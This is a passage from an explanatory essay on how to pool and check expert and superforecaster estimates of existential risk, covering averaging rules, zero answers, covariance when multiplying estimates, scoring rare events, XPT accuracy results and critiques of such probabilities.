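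The sceptics and the concerned experts in the 2023 debate about AI seemed to hold rival views, which counts in favour of the arithmetic mean. However, the arithmetic mean treats each panellist's view as equally likely to be right, which gives one unusual person a lot of influence. If 99 people say 0.001% and one says 50%, the mean is 0.5%, about 500 times what nearly everyone believes. An organiser who uses it should be ready to defend a 1% chance that this one person is right.

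The organiser should choose the rule for calculating the headline figure before anyone answers, because afterwards it is too easy to pick a rule that gives the result they want. It also helps to publish the other averages and the individual answers, so that readers who disagree with the choice can recalculate the figure.

### Answers of exactly zero

Seven of the 163 XPT answers on extinction from AI were exactly zero, and six of those came from superforecasters. A single zero makes the geometric mean zero, regardless of the other answers. If the geometric mean of odds is used, a single answer of 100% makes the combined probability 100%, unless another answer is zero, in which case the mean is undefined.

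Grilo left the zeros out. This makes the calculation workable but removes the most optimistic people, so the result is too high as a summary of the whole panel. Replacing each zero with a tiny number keeps those people in, but the result depends on the number chosen. Suppose a sixth panellist joins the five and says zero. The geometric mean of odds is 0.15% if the organiser replaces that zero with one in a million, but 0.005%, about 32 times smaller, if the organiser uses one in a quadrillion.

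Most people who type zero probably mean that the risk is too small to bother with, not that extinction is logically impossible. The organiser can ask them whether they would say more or less than one in a million, then one in a billion, and record where they stop, though the lightning experiment suggests that mentioning very small odds may itself lower their answers. When it is too late to ask, the median and the arithmetic mean are safer, because neither depends on how small a "zero" really is.

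### Multiply first, then average

A panel that splits its estimate into a hazard and a response must also choose whether to multiply each person's two figures and average the products, or average each figure across the panel and multiply the averages. Suppose Expert A puts the chance that a hazard arises at 50% and the chance that people fail to avert a catastrophe if it does at 80%. Expert B puts these chances at 2% and 5%.

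| | Hazard arises | Not averted, given the hazard | Catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 50% | 80% | 40% |
| Expert B | 2% | 5% | 0.1% |
| Average | 26% | 42.5% | 20% |

Multiplying the two averages gives 26% × 42.5%, or 11%, barely half of the 20% in the corner of the table. The difference is the *covariance* between the two columns, which measures how far people who are above average on one figure are also above average on the other:

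average of products = product of averages + covariance

A's estimate is 24 percentage points above the average for the hazard and 37.5 above it for the response, and B's estimates are below by the same amounts. The covariance is therefore 0.24 × 0.375, or 9%. Adding this to the product of the averages, 11%, gives the average of the products, 20%. If the experts swapped their second figures, so that A thought the hazard likely but easy to handle, the average of the products would be 2%, but the product of the averages would still be 11%.

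Real panels resemble the original table more than the swapped one. *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that XPT participants who worried about one danger tended to worry about the others. If people who are pessimistic about hazards are usually also pessimistic about the response, multiplying the averages will give too low a risk.

The 11% also reflects an odd belief, namely that A or B is right about the hazard, that A or B is right about the response, and that being right about one is unrelated to being right about the other. Someone who thinks that one of the experts is right about both should say 20%. For that person, the hazard arising would be strong evidence for A, who expected it, over B, who thought it very unlikely. The chance of failing to avert the catastrophe would then be 20% / 26%, or about 77%, rather than the 42.5% at the bottom of the column. A report that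 gives the panel's chance of averting as 57.5% would therefore be far too optimistic about cases where the hazard arises.

The geometric mean of probabilities gives 2% whether the experts' figures are multiplied first or pooled first. The geometric mean of odds gives 2.5% if they are multiplied first and 3.9% if they are pooled first, so switching to it still leaves a result that depends on the order.

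The organiser should keep each person's answers together, multiply them, and pool only the results. This requires everyone to answer every part. If virologists estimate the hazard and vaccine specialists estimate the response, nobody can know how pessimism about one relates to pessimism about the other. The organiser could still try different pairings of their estimates, which in the example give results anywhere from 2% to 20%. Reporting that range is more honest than reporting 11%.

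### Repairing answers that contradict each other

Keeping answers together doesn't help if one person's answers are inconsistent, such as a higher probability for extinction than for existential catastrophe. If the organiser can't go back and ask that person, they can adjust the figures by calculation. *Scalable Algorithms for Aggregating Disparate Forecasts of Probability*, by Predd, Kulkarni and colleagues, describes a panel that forecasts two events and the chance that both happen.

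| | Alice | Bob | Chris | Average | Repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First event | 75% | 60% | 95% | 77% | 77% |
| Second event | 20% | 10% | 0% | 10% | 18% |
| Both events | 10% | 10% | 60% | 27% | 18% |

Chris thinks the second event can't happen but gives a 60% chance that both will. The averages are also inconsistent, since 27% for both events is more than the 10% for the second alone. The repair uses Osherson and Vardi's *coherent approximation principle*, which selects the consistent set of probabilities with the smallest total squared difference from people's estimates. Here it moves the two conflicting averages to their midpoint.

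Averages can be inconsistent even when every judge is consistent. In another example from Predd and colleagues, each judge gives consistent answers but skips one of the three questions. The average probability is 10% for the second event and 20% for both events happening, because a different set of judges answered each question. This can easily happen on a panel whose members answer only in their own field.

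Ordinary methods are too slow to find the nearest consistent set when there are thousands of related forecasts. Predd and colleagues instead make the forecasts consistent within one small group of related events at a time, cycling through the groups until the figures settle. Each adjustment moves the figures closer to every possible consistent set. The actual outcomes always form a consistent set, so the adjusted forecasts never have a larger total squared error than the originals.

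That guarantee is less useful for existential risk than it sounds. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, the two means that contradicted each other were 16.2% for disaster from AI in general and 19.4% for disaster from losing control of it. The principle would change both to about 17.3%, giving more weight to the first because more people answered that question. The figures would then be consistent, but they would also imply that AI has no chance of causing the disaster in any other way, even if no respondent believes that.

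Squared differences also work badly for small probabilities. If someone gives existential catastrophe a 0.001% chance and extinction a 0.1% chance, the repair sets both to about 0.05%, which raises the lower figure fiftyfold but only halves the higher one. When possible, it is better to show people their contradictions and let them choose which answer to change.

### Tests on questions with known answers

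Satopää and colleagues tested several of the rules on 69 geopolitical questions whose outcomes are now known, using answers from about 1,300 people. The extremised geometric mean of odds did best, and the ordinary geometric mean of odds beat both the arithmetic mean and the median.

Hanea, Wilkinson and colleagues (2021) made a broader comparison in *Mathematically aggregating experts' predictions of possible futures*. They tested 21 rules, though only six on all the data, which covered two sets of geopolitical questions and 25 psychology and social science findings that other researchers had tried to replicate. An extremised arithmetic mean performed best overall, and the plain mean and the median were often among the worst, but the gaps were small. On one set of geopolitical questions, the *Brier score*, which averages the squared difference between forecast and outcome, ranged only from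 0.09 to 0.10. The researchers also used the known outcomes to choose how strongly to extremise, which is impossible when forecasting extinction.

The geometric mean of odds also performed best, by a narrow margin, on about 850 resolved Metaculus questions. Results for extremising were more mixed. Extremising by a factor of 2.5 gave a slightly better score on squared error but a clearly worse logarithmic score, which penalises confident mistakes much more heavily. Giving more weight to recent forecasts improved accuracy more than switching from the arithmetic mean to the geometric mean of odds did.

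In nearly all these tests, pooling was more accurate than relying on one person. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* found that, on 38 XPT questions with known answers, the median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than the typical individual's, but no more accurate than a simple formula that extended the current trend.

Most of the evidence for accuracy weights comes from experts estimating quantities rather than judging yes-or-no events. *The Value of Performance Weights and Discussion in Aggregated Expert Judgements*, by Hanea, Burgman and colleagues, cites a study in which performance-weighted averages did better than equal weights in 54 of 73 professional panels. For yes-or-no events, an organiser needs many more test questions to tell skill from luck. When Hanea and Burgman's team applied Cooke's weights to one year of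 geopolitical forecasts, the improvement was too small to be statistically significant. For existential risk, the organiser would also have to assume that people who do well on short-range questions are better judges of extinction.

This evidence is of little help in choosing a rule for very small probabilities. In the 2021 comparison, the events happened between 19% and 52% of the time. Extremising helped because the average forecast was already on the right side of 50% more than 84% of the time, so moving it further from 50% usually brought it closer to the truth. Everyone who uses the five panellists' answers will agree that the risk is below 50%, but they want to know whether it is 12% or 0.05%.

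The Brier score barely changes between one small probability and another. If the true chance of an event is 0.1%, forecasting 1% adds (0.01 − 0.001)², or about 0.00008, to the expected squared error. The differences between rules in the 2021 comparison were over a hundred times as large. Checking how often such events happen would take an enormous number of questions. Among 100,000 independent events, about ten would happen if each had a chance of 1 in 10,000, and about one if each had a chance of 1 in 100,000. No forecasting site has nearly that many questions about comparable dangers. The choice of rule therefore has to rest mostly on the theoretical arguments about shared information and rival pictures, which don't all support the same rule.

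### Calculating or talking it through

A group can also agree on one figure through discussion, as in a Sheffield workshop. This lets people share evidence that a formula would leave out, like the two halves of the clue in Arieli's example. But outsiders can't check how the group weighed its members' views.

The forecasting tournament that supplied Hanea and Burgman's data used the IDEA protocol, so participants discussed the questions but didn't have to agree. Most participants became more accurate after the discussion. No comparison group answered twice without discussion, so some of the gain may have come from thinking about the question again. People who posted more comments and shared more material also scored better, but this may be because good forecasters take more interest.

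Participants also became more confident after discussion, but their confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy. A group that reaches a narrow range of estimates through discussion hasn't necessarily learned much. In this tournament, the answers were about as closely related after discussion as before, although discussion might make people's errors more alike in general, which would leave less for averaging to cancel out.

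Few people changed their minds in the XPT, so requiring agreement would have led to deadlock or a compromise that almost nobody believed. Someone who has heard the objections and still gives an unusual answer may also know something the others don't. Hanea and colleagues suggest this as a reason the median, which ignores how extreme such answers are, did poorly in their comparison when people had discussed the questions first. For existential risk, discussion is therefore most useful before the last round of private answers. The organiser can then calculate the pooled figure from answers people actually hold, and show how far apart those answers remain.

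## Checking the forecasters against what has happened

The pooled figure depends on whose answers go into it, whatever rule the organiser uses to combine them. The XPT's experts gave a median 6% chance of extinction by 2100, and its superforecasters gave 1%. Nobody can compare the two groups' accuracy by waiting to see whether extinction happens, so people have had to look for indirect evidence, and they disagree about which group it favours.

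### What survival can show

Suppose someone gives equal weight to two forecasts of human extinction by 2100, one of 6% and one of 1%. The first implies a 94% chance of survival and the second 99%. If humanity survives, the weight on the 6% forecast should fall from 50% to 0.94 / (0.94 + 0.99), or 48.7%, a shift of 1.3 percentage points after decades of waiting. Survival is also the only result anyone could record, so scoring extinction forecasts always favours the lowest one, even if the danger was real and humanity was lucky.

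Rare events that leave survivors are easier to score, but not by much. In an interview published by Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, the Forecasting Research Institute's research director points out that if people forecast a set of one-in-a-billion events, probably none of them will happen. Someone who said 1% and someone who said one in a million will then look equally good. The table shows this for the two usual scoring rules, where 0 is a perfect score under both. (This version of the Brier score counts the error on both outcomes, so its worst value is 2.)

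| Forecast | Brier, event happens | Brier, no event | Logarithmic, event happens | Logarithmic, no event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.96 | 0.0002 | −4.6 | −0.01 |
| 1 in a million | 2.00 | almost 0 | −13.8 | almost 0 |

Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, recommend the logarithmic rule because it separates the two forecasters clearly if the event happens. A forecaster who calls an event impossible gets a score of minus infinity if it happens, and no later score can make up for that. Under either rule, though, the two forecasters' scores stay nearly equal as long as the event doesn't happen.

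Some scholars would penalize underestimates more than overestimates, since missing a real danger is the worse mistake. Karger and colleagues think this would confuse forecasters and damage the field's credibility. They would rather collect unbiased forecasts and let policymakers add caution afterwards.

The main substitute for waiting to see whether forecasts come true is *reciprocal scoring*. The organiser randomly splits people with good forecasting records into two teams, and each team predicts the other's median answer, so the organiser can score a forecast about 2100 within days. If a team knows only that the other is careful and accurate, its best guess at the other's answer should be its own best estimate of the truth. In earlier experiments by Karger and others, people who predicted one another's answers were often as accurate about real events as people who predicted the events directly.

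Those experiments covered short-range questions, and nobody knows how well the method works over decades. The method fails if two teams agree because they share a mistake or use the same shortcut, such as copying a famous published number. Copying is a realistic worry, because Karger recalls XPT experts who argued that they were basing their forecasts on Ord's book.

### The 38 questions with answers

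The more direct check uses the tournament's short-range questions. In *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025), the Forecasting Research Institute scored 38 questions that had resolved by the middle of that year. Superforecasters and experts answering in their own field were almost equally accurate. The gap between the most and least accurate groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations, roughly the distance between the 50th and 57th percentiles, and was not statistically significant.

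Both groups beat a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. But the typical participant did not beat a rule that predicted no change. Many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen, or quantities that change slowly, so forecasters had little room to show skill.

The groups nearly tied overall, but the results differed greatly between subjects. The first four rows below show the probability each group gave to what happened, and the last two show median forecasts for 2024.

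| Question | Superforecasters | Experts | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best AI score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% | Higher than most expected |
| Best AI score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% | Higher than most expected |
| Best AI score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% | Higher than most expected |
| AI reaches gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% | Happened in July 2025 |
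| Cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity | $4.50 per kg | $3.50 per kg | $7.50 per kg |
| Carbon dioxide captured from the air | 0.32 million tonnes | 0.60 million tonnes | 0.01 million tonnes |

On AI, the experts gave each of the four outcomes that occurred between two and four times the probability that the superforecasters did. These results are far from independent, because the same general improvement in language models lies behind all of them. The evidence for the experts' view of AI progress is therefore probably closer to the ratio for a single question than to the figure of about 65 to 1 produced by multiplying all four ratios. Both groups did badly, with the experts giving these outcomes an average probability of 24.6% and the superforecasters 9.7%.

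These results support trusting the experts about the speed of AI progress, which is only one part of an estimate of extinction risk. Someone can expect rapid progress and still think people will keep AI under control. The sceptics in the 2023 debate, for example, expected very powerful AI by 2100 but saw almost no risk of existential catastrophe by then.

The Forecasting Research Institute also divided participants into quarters by their scores on the 38 questions and compared their estimates of risk by 2100. The correlations between accuracy and estimated risk were close to zero for every danger, and none was statistically significant. We therefore can't argue for the superforecasters' figures on the grounds that better forecasters see less danger, or for the experts' figures on the grounds that better forecasters see more.

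Accuracy and risk estimates may still be related. A score based on 38 questions, many of them easy, is a noisy measure of someone's ability, and noise can hide a real correlation. The questions were also poorly suited to separating the people most worried about AI from those least worried. Before most of the results were in, Karger had noticed that the two groups made similar short-range forecasts, and so expected the accuracy check to be "muddled". If both groups predict the same thing for 2024, the outcome can't distinguish between them. Karger compares the problem to being at the start of a curve, where one that will stay flat looks like one that will rise exponentially.

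The next questions resolve in 2030, and some of them should distinguish better between the experts and the superforecasters. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people at every kind of task) exists. The experts gave this a 9% chance and the superforecasters 1%.

### Later forecasts of AI progress

At the end of 2024, the AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, asked its readers to forecast 2025. The 421 people who answered held more extreme views. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, and three-quarters gave such machines more than a 10% chance of leading to an extremely bad outcome like human extinction. If worried people exaggerate everything to do with AI, their forecasts for 2025 should have been much too high.

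According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, the median forecast for FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, was 40%, and the best model scored 40.7%. On RE-Bench, which measures performance on AI research tasks, the median forecast was 1.1 and the actual score was 1.13. The forecasters were too optimistic about a test of fixing real software bugs (88% forecast, 80.9% actual). They were too pessimistic about using a computer (60% forecast, 72.6% actual) and especially about cybersecurity competitions (62% forecast, 82% actual).

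The respondents made larger errors on questions that weren't about benchmarks. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach a combined revenue of $16 billion a year, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. They gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of the risk from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from medium to high, which it did. Many had argued that models would struggle to invent new kinds of weapon, but a model could also be rated high for giving real help to someone with basic training. The respondents clearly overestimated only public concern. The median respondent expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, and about 0.6% did.

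So people who are alarmed about AI's long-run effects can still make good one-year forecasts. This answers the crude charge that pessimists are bad forecasters, but it gives no reason to believe their figures for extinction. Within the survey, people who expected human-level machines by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected them later. The later group did slightly better, but the difference was not statistically significant. No superforecaster panel answered the same questions for comparison.

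Superforecasters have since moved towards the experts, at least on how much AI will matter. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports how its standing panel rated AI's technological importance in 2040, first in the summer of 2025 and again nine months later. On the ten-point scale, credit cards are a 7, electricity an 8 and agriculture a 9. Among the 264 members who answered both times, the average superforecaster's rating rose from 7.50 to 7.89 and the average expert's from 7.86 to 8.06.

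On some questions the superforecasters now expect faster progress than the experts do. They thought AI would manage software tasks that take a person eight hours, with 80% reliability, by 2028, while the experts said 2030. Both groups gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median superforecaster expects it in 2047 and the median expert in 2050. Allowing for the 20% chance that it doesn't happen this century, the experts' figures imply roughly a 40% chance by 2050.

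Even the revised forecasts look too slow. In April and May 2026, when the best model could reliably complete tasks of about 1.5 hours, experts expected that length to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and superforecasters expected 3.5. Before the survey closed, METR had already measured a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3.1 hours.

The groups may be converging on how powerful AI will be while still disagreeing about its risks. A 9 on the scale means only that AI will be as important as agriculture, so a forecaster can give that rating without expecting a catastrophe. About 70% of the panel's superforecasters expect AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next twenty years, compared with 57.5% of its experts.

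*AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports that AI systems caught up with superforecasters in May on questions generated from datasets. One system has since overtaken them on questions from prediction markets, which require more judgement about unusual events. Anyone who trusts superforecasters about extinction because of their short-range scores should, by the same reasoning, trust these systems at least as much. Most people would hesitate to do so because a good record on next month's questions may not carry over to 2100, but that concern applies to human forecasters too.

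### People who predict other people well

The strongest evidence for the lower figures comes from the XPT's questions about what other participants would say. Accuracy on these questions is called intersubjective accuracy. For each group, Clancy reports the chance of extinction from all causes by 2100 given by the fifth of participants who scored best on this measure and the fifth who scored worst.

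| | Best at predicting others | Worst at predicting others |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.4% | 7% |
| Experts | 1.1% | 32% |

Clancy interprets this to mean that people who can predict their opponents' answers probably understand their opponents' arguments best, and that these people end up less worried. Another explanation is that people tend to use their own opinion as a guide to everyone else's. Suppose the superforecasters' median is 1%, and one participant believes 1% while another believes 30%. If both assume that others think somewhat as they do, the first will predict the median more accurately, even if the second is right about extinction. The score therefore partly measures how close someone's own opinion is to the median.

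This explanation fits Karger and colleagues' finding, in the journal paper on the tournament, that the people most convinced of the danger from AI overestimated how much danger others saw in it. But it doesn't explain everything. If holding ordinary opinions were all that counted, the estimates of the best-scoring experts should have been spread between the superforecasters' 1% and their own group's 6%, yet they were at the bottom of that range. There may still be some real relationship between understanding others and worrying less, but each fifth contains fewer than twenty people.

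The 2025 accuracy check partly tests whether people who predict others well give lower estimates of risk because they have better judgement. If they do, people who scored well on real events should also have given lower estimates, but they didn't. The intersubjective result may still reflect a skill that short-range questions don't measure, though it has lost its most obvious support.

Karger and colleagues suspect that the most worried participants were looking for confirmation of what they already believed. These participants made extreme long-range forecasts but ordinary short-range ones, as if they were bolder when they could not soon be proved wrong. But someone who sincerely believes that the danger will come with much more advanced AI would make the same forecasts. To distinguish the two explanations, an organiser could tell a random half of the participants that their long-range answers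 will be published under their names, and see whether their forecasts are less extreme than the other half's.

### Worry about asteroids

Forecasters who are pessimistic about one risk also tend to be pessimistic about others that should have little to do with it. Participants in the XPT estimated the chance that, before 2100, a natural event such as an asteroid, a solar flare or a supervolcano would kill more than 10% of humanity within five years. According to Clancy, the third of participants most worried about AI put this chance at 0.14%, and the least worried third put it at 0.01%.

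Clancy infers that either the experts are too gloomy in general or the superforecasters are too cheerful, and thinks the first is more likely. Gloomy people may choose to study catastrophes, but there is no obvious reason for overly cheerful people to take up forecasting and do well at it. Superforecasters also learn when they were too optimistic, while experts on catastrophe rarely get that kind of feedback.

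The numbers don't show which third is wrong. A 0.14% chance over the 77 years to 2100 amounts to one such disaster every 55,000 years, and 0.01% to one every 770,000. Geologists could help estimate how often eruptions and impacts that large occur, and if the true rate is nearer the first figure, the worried participants are the accurate ones. The forecasts also depend on whether an eruption that ruined several harvests would kill a tenth of humanity. People who think civilisation is fragile will give higher figures for this risk, as well as for pandemics and AI, and they may have good reasons.

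Feedback also supports the superforecasters' case less than it seems to. On most short-range questions, people score well by expecting things to stay as they are, which is why the no-change rule did so well on the 38 questions. Forecasters who get such feedback for years learn to distrust dramatic predictions. That distrust is sound for ordinary politics, but it may also have led superforecasters to give the olympiad result a 2.3% chance.

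Selection also affects both groups. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that three superforecasters refused to join the XPT because they thought the experts were plainly wrong and would rather do crosswords. The most frightened experts may have been too busy trying to prevent disasters to join. A commenter on *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* noted that 51% of the experts dropped out, against 19% of the superforecasters, and suspected that those who stayed were unusually open to strange ideas. Another pointed out that several forecasters with outstanding recent records, including the group Samotsvety, put the chance of an AI catastrophe higher than the average superforecaster does. These are only a few cases that the commenter happened to notice, but they show that forecasters with good records don't always give low figures.

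Karger declines to choose between the groups and warns against assuming that the truth lies between them. Both medians may be far too high if people can't tell one in a million from 1%, or too low if the world is changing faster than either group realises.

### Biological attacks that didn't happen

A few older panels of experts forecast disasters over periods that have now ended. *Anatomizing Chemical and Biological Non-State Adversaries* (Ackerman, Johns and colleagues, 2014) describes a project in which futurists and biosecurity experts estimated the chance that various groups would carry out a biological attack between 2013 and 2022. Clancy added up the probabilities to get the number of attacks the panel expected, and found that there was "apparently" one.

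The midpoint estimates imply 2.75 attacks, but they may not be as seriously exaggerated as they look, because small counts of random events vary a lot. If attacks happen independently and a forecast expects λ of them, the chance of seeing exactly one is λ × e^(−λ).

| Estimates used | Attacks expected | Chance of exactly one |
|---|---|---|
| Low end of each range | 1.23 | 36% |
| Midpoint | 2.75 | 18% |
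| High end of each range | 5.4 | 2% |

The outcome is strong evidence against the high estimates, but it favours the low estimates over the midpoints by only two to one. If one attack tends to inspire others, a quiet decade is less surprising, so the evidence is weaker. The number of attacks counted also depends on what qualifies as an attack and whether anyone noticed it.

Clancy uses the result because the XPT superforecasters' median was similar to the 15th to 20th percentile of the experts' answers, so the accuracy of low estimates in 2022 might hint that low estimates will be accurate later. However, no superforecasters took part in the 2014 project, and an attack that kills a few people requires far less than a pathogen that could kill everyone. An expert could overestimate the number of amateurs with poison and still be right about the danger from a single state laboratory.

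In an earlier survey, in 2005, Senator Richard Lugar asked security experts for the chance of a nuclear attack somewhere in the world over the next ten years. A passage reproduced by Johns Hopkins APL (2024), a research laboratory that works for the US government, gives their average answer as 29.2%. No such attack happened. A forecast of 29.2% implies a 70.8% chance of no attack, and a forecast of 1% implies a 99% chance, so the outcome favours the lower forecast by only 1.4 to 1. Two misses of this kind only suggest that such forecasts are too high, though a dozen independent ones would be strong evidence of it.

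The other comparison that Clancy cites concerns programmes to reduce poverty rather than disasters. In a 2023 study, academics and superforecasters predicted the effects of these programmes two to nine years after they began. The two groups' best guesses were about equally accurate, but the superforecasters were better at giving a range that contained the true effect. This is a reason to favour them when a question calls for stating uncertainty honestly, but it is weaker evidence about their estimates of probabilities near zero, where there is no range to check.

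### Predicting the remedies

An estimate of the chance of averting a catastrophe relies on a different kind of forecast, about how soon protective technology will arrive. The clean energy questions in the XPT are the nearest test of such forecasts, and both superforecasters and experts expected too much progress. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost 1.7 times the superforecasters' median forecast and 2.1 times the experts'. The superforecasters forecast that machines would capture 32 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as they did, and the experts forecast 60 times as much.

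The experts were therefore closer on AI and further off on energy, and they expected faster progress than the superforecasters did in both. Their success with AI is less impressive as a result, because specialists may tend to expect a lot from the technology they study, which would make them look prescient whenever a field happens to move fast. Since different specialists answered the AI and energy questions, this pattern can't be due to one group's optimism alone, though specialists in general could share the tendency.

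This combination of errors is worrying for existential risk, because forecasters underestimated progress in AI, which may be a hazard, and overestimated progress in two technologies meant to reduce a danger. In the earlier example of a race between AI and a method for making it safe, the early arrival of AI cut the chance of having the method in time from 50% to 20%. If the method were also late, the chance would be even lower.

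Two energy technologies are weak evidence for a general rule about remedies. Some remedies, like the Covid vaccines, come quickly, and AI companies' revenue, which depends on customers as well as inventions, also grew faster than forecasters expected. The carbon capture forecast does illustrate the gap between having a working device and having enough of them to be useful. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air already existed in 2022, but the forecasters misjudged how much they would capture two years later. A panel that estimates when a vaccine or a safety method will exist should also estimate when enough people will be using it.

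## Deciding whether to rely on the combined figure

Even if a panel defines its event precisely, questions people carefully and pools their answers sensibly, a government may still have no good reason to act on the result. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) give the best-known version of this objection in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They accept such forecasts as research or as a guide for a private company. But a government has to justify a restriction to the people it restricts, and they don't think it can do that with a number nobody can explain.

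### Whether the numbers have a basis

Most risk estimates rely on a *reference class*, a set of similar past events such as accidents among drivers in the same city. Choosing a different class might change a car insurer's estimate by 20%, a difference insurers can tolerate. For AI, people have tried using the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor think none of these helps to predict whether people will build superintelligence or lose control of it. A tested theory could make up for the lack of similar past events, as physics partly does for asteroids, but nobody has such a theory of technology and politics.

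A forecaster's record can prove little about their skill at estimating small probabilities, as a thought experiment shows. Forecasters F and G both know the true probability of every event, but G never gives a probability below 1%. They forecast different events, with true probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 1. F would need about 100 million forecasts to have a 95% chance of a better logarithmic score than G. Only one event in a hundred has a true probability below 1%, and G's floor worsens the score on those events by less than 0.01 on average. The average gap across all events is therefore on the order of 0.01², and the number of forecasts needed to detect it is on the order of 1/0.01⁴.

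F needs far fewer forecasts if both forecasters answer the same questions, because luck then affects their scores in much the same way. About 100,000 would be enough, including 1,000 with true probabilities below 1%. That is a large but imaginable number, so overestimates of ordinary rare events can be detected. Forecasts of extinction can't be tested this way, because nobody has 1,000 resolved questions about anything comparable.

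In *Stop trusting the extinction math*, the journalist Shendruk (2026) also applies the objection to pooling, which she describes as "turning a bunch of baseless numbers into a single baseless number". Her objection holds for errors that all forecasters share. Suppose each forecaster's error has a shared part and a private part, each typically one order of magnitude. One person's total error is then about 1.4 orders of magnitude (the square root of 1² + 1²). Averaging the logarithms of 100 answers cuts the private part to 0.1 but does not reduce the shared part, so the total falls only to about 1.0.

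People who refuse to give a number still make judgements about probability, however. Hickman (2024), in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, points out that Narayanan and Kapoor express theirs in words such as "negligible", which readers interpret differently. When Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist with a 15% estimate, Narayanan and Kapoor replied that 15% was about a thousand times what they would call optimistic, which puts their threshold for optimism near 0.015%. They also predict that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk. A commenter on their essay asks how they can know this if the risks are too uncertain to estimate.

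Numbers also make mistakes easier to find. Hickman imagines a sceptic who puts the risk from AI at one in a million, but who would raise it to one in a thousand if an AI-enabled cyberattack shut down the US power grid for a day. The sceptic gives such an attack a 1% chance. That scenario alone then contributes a risk of 1% of one in a thousand, or one in 100,000, which is ten times the sceptic's total. Nobody could have spotted this inconsistency if the sceptic had only called the risk "negligible" and said they would be "more concerned" after an attack.

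Hickman cites the war in Ukraine as evidence that forecasts of one-off events can be useful. Forecasters on Metaculus put the chance of a Russian invasion at 34% in mid-December 2021 and 70% on 11 February 2022, while some newspapers were still flatly denying that it would happen. Russia invaded on 24 February. This is a good answer to anyone who rejects all probabilities for unique events, but it is weaker support for estimates of extinction, which has no precedents to draw on, unlike war.

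The argument that every decision implies a probability has a limit too. A government that rejects an expensive measure may only have judged that the risk is below some level. It doesn't need to know whether the risk is 1% or one in a billion.

### What a review of the methods found

*An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood* (Beard, Rowe and Fox, 2020) examines 67 published claims about 13 kinds of hazard. It rates ten methods on how well they use the evidence (rigour), how well they handle uncertainty, how easily a small research group can apply them (accessibility), and how much they help with policy and communication (utility).

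| Method | Rigour | Uncertainty | Accessibility | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophical arguments from humanity's place in history | Very low | Very low | High | Very low |
| Extrapolation and simple models | Low | Low | High | Low |
| Fault trees, which map how failures combine | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Bayesian networks, which also model how failures influence each other | High/medium | High | Low | Medium |
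| Adapting large scientific models | High | High | Very low | High |
| One person's opinion | Low/medium | Very low | High | Low |
| Surveys of opinion | Medium | Low | Medium | Low |
| Weighting people by their record | Low/medium | Low | Low | Low |
| Structured methods such as Delphi | High/medium | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Prediction markets | Medium | Low | Medium | Low |

No method came out best overall, and each scored low or very low on at least one criterion. The ratings are the reviewers' informal judgements. They thought researchers should use structured methods much more, especially for AI, where every estimate they found relied at least partly on opinion. The XPT has since used a structured approach on a large scale, and its participants still disagreed widely, so structured methods don't guarantee a narrower range of estimates.

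Beard and colleagues complain most sharply that researchers keep repeating weak estimates when better ones exist. For example, writers on existential risk widely cite a 1990 figure for the frequency of supervolcanic eruptions, though it is higher than most other estimates and volcanologists often consider it pessimistic. Published calculations can also be unreliable. Two teams used the same simple model to estimate the chance that research on modified influenza would start a pandemic, and their answers differed by more than seven orders of magnitude. Beard and colleagues blame much of the bad practice on researchers' concern for their reputations, since admitting uncertainty makes them seem less credible and showing their reasoning gives critics something to attack.

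Seth Baum, director of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, responded the same year in *Quantifying the Probability of Existential Catastrophe*. Beard and colleagues had set the threshold for existential catastrophe at the collapse of civilisation. Baum replied that most of the studies they reviewed never estimated whether an event would be that severe. For example, a study that estimates only the chance of nuclear war leaves out how well the survivors would cope.

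Baum also noticed that the methods with the best results are the hardest to use. The table mostly supports this, although weighting people by their record is both difficult and poorly rated. Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *Existential Risk Assessment*, accepted that there is a trade-off but thought researchers could easily improve on both counts. Stating how uncertain an estimate is, for example, takes almost no extra work. Baum's last point, the most useful for anyone deciding whether to commission a panel, is that an action that reduces a risk and has no downside is worth taking whatever the size of the risk, so the decision doesn't require an estimate.

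### Eight reasons for the disagreement

A blogger writing as titotal (2026), in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, tries to explain why estimates differ by so many orders of magnitude:

1. Every estimate includes some made-up numbers.
2. The available data describe much smaller events.
3. Probabilities have no natural lower limit. Someone guessing Tanzania's population knows that it is under a billion, but nothing similar stops a guess about extinction from being a million times too high.
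4. People anchor on whatever figures they have just seen.
5. People confuse humility with giving a moderately high probability.
6. Errors multiply along a chain of steps.
7. Other biases push in both directions. Films make some disasters easy to imagine, while habit makes people expect life to go on as normal.
8. People copy respected colleagues.

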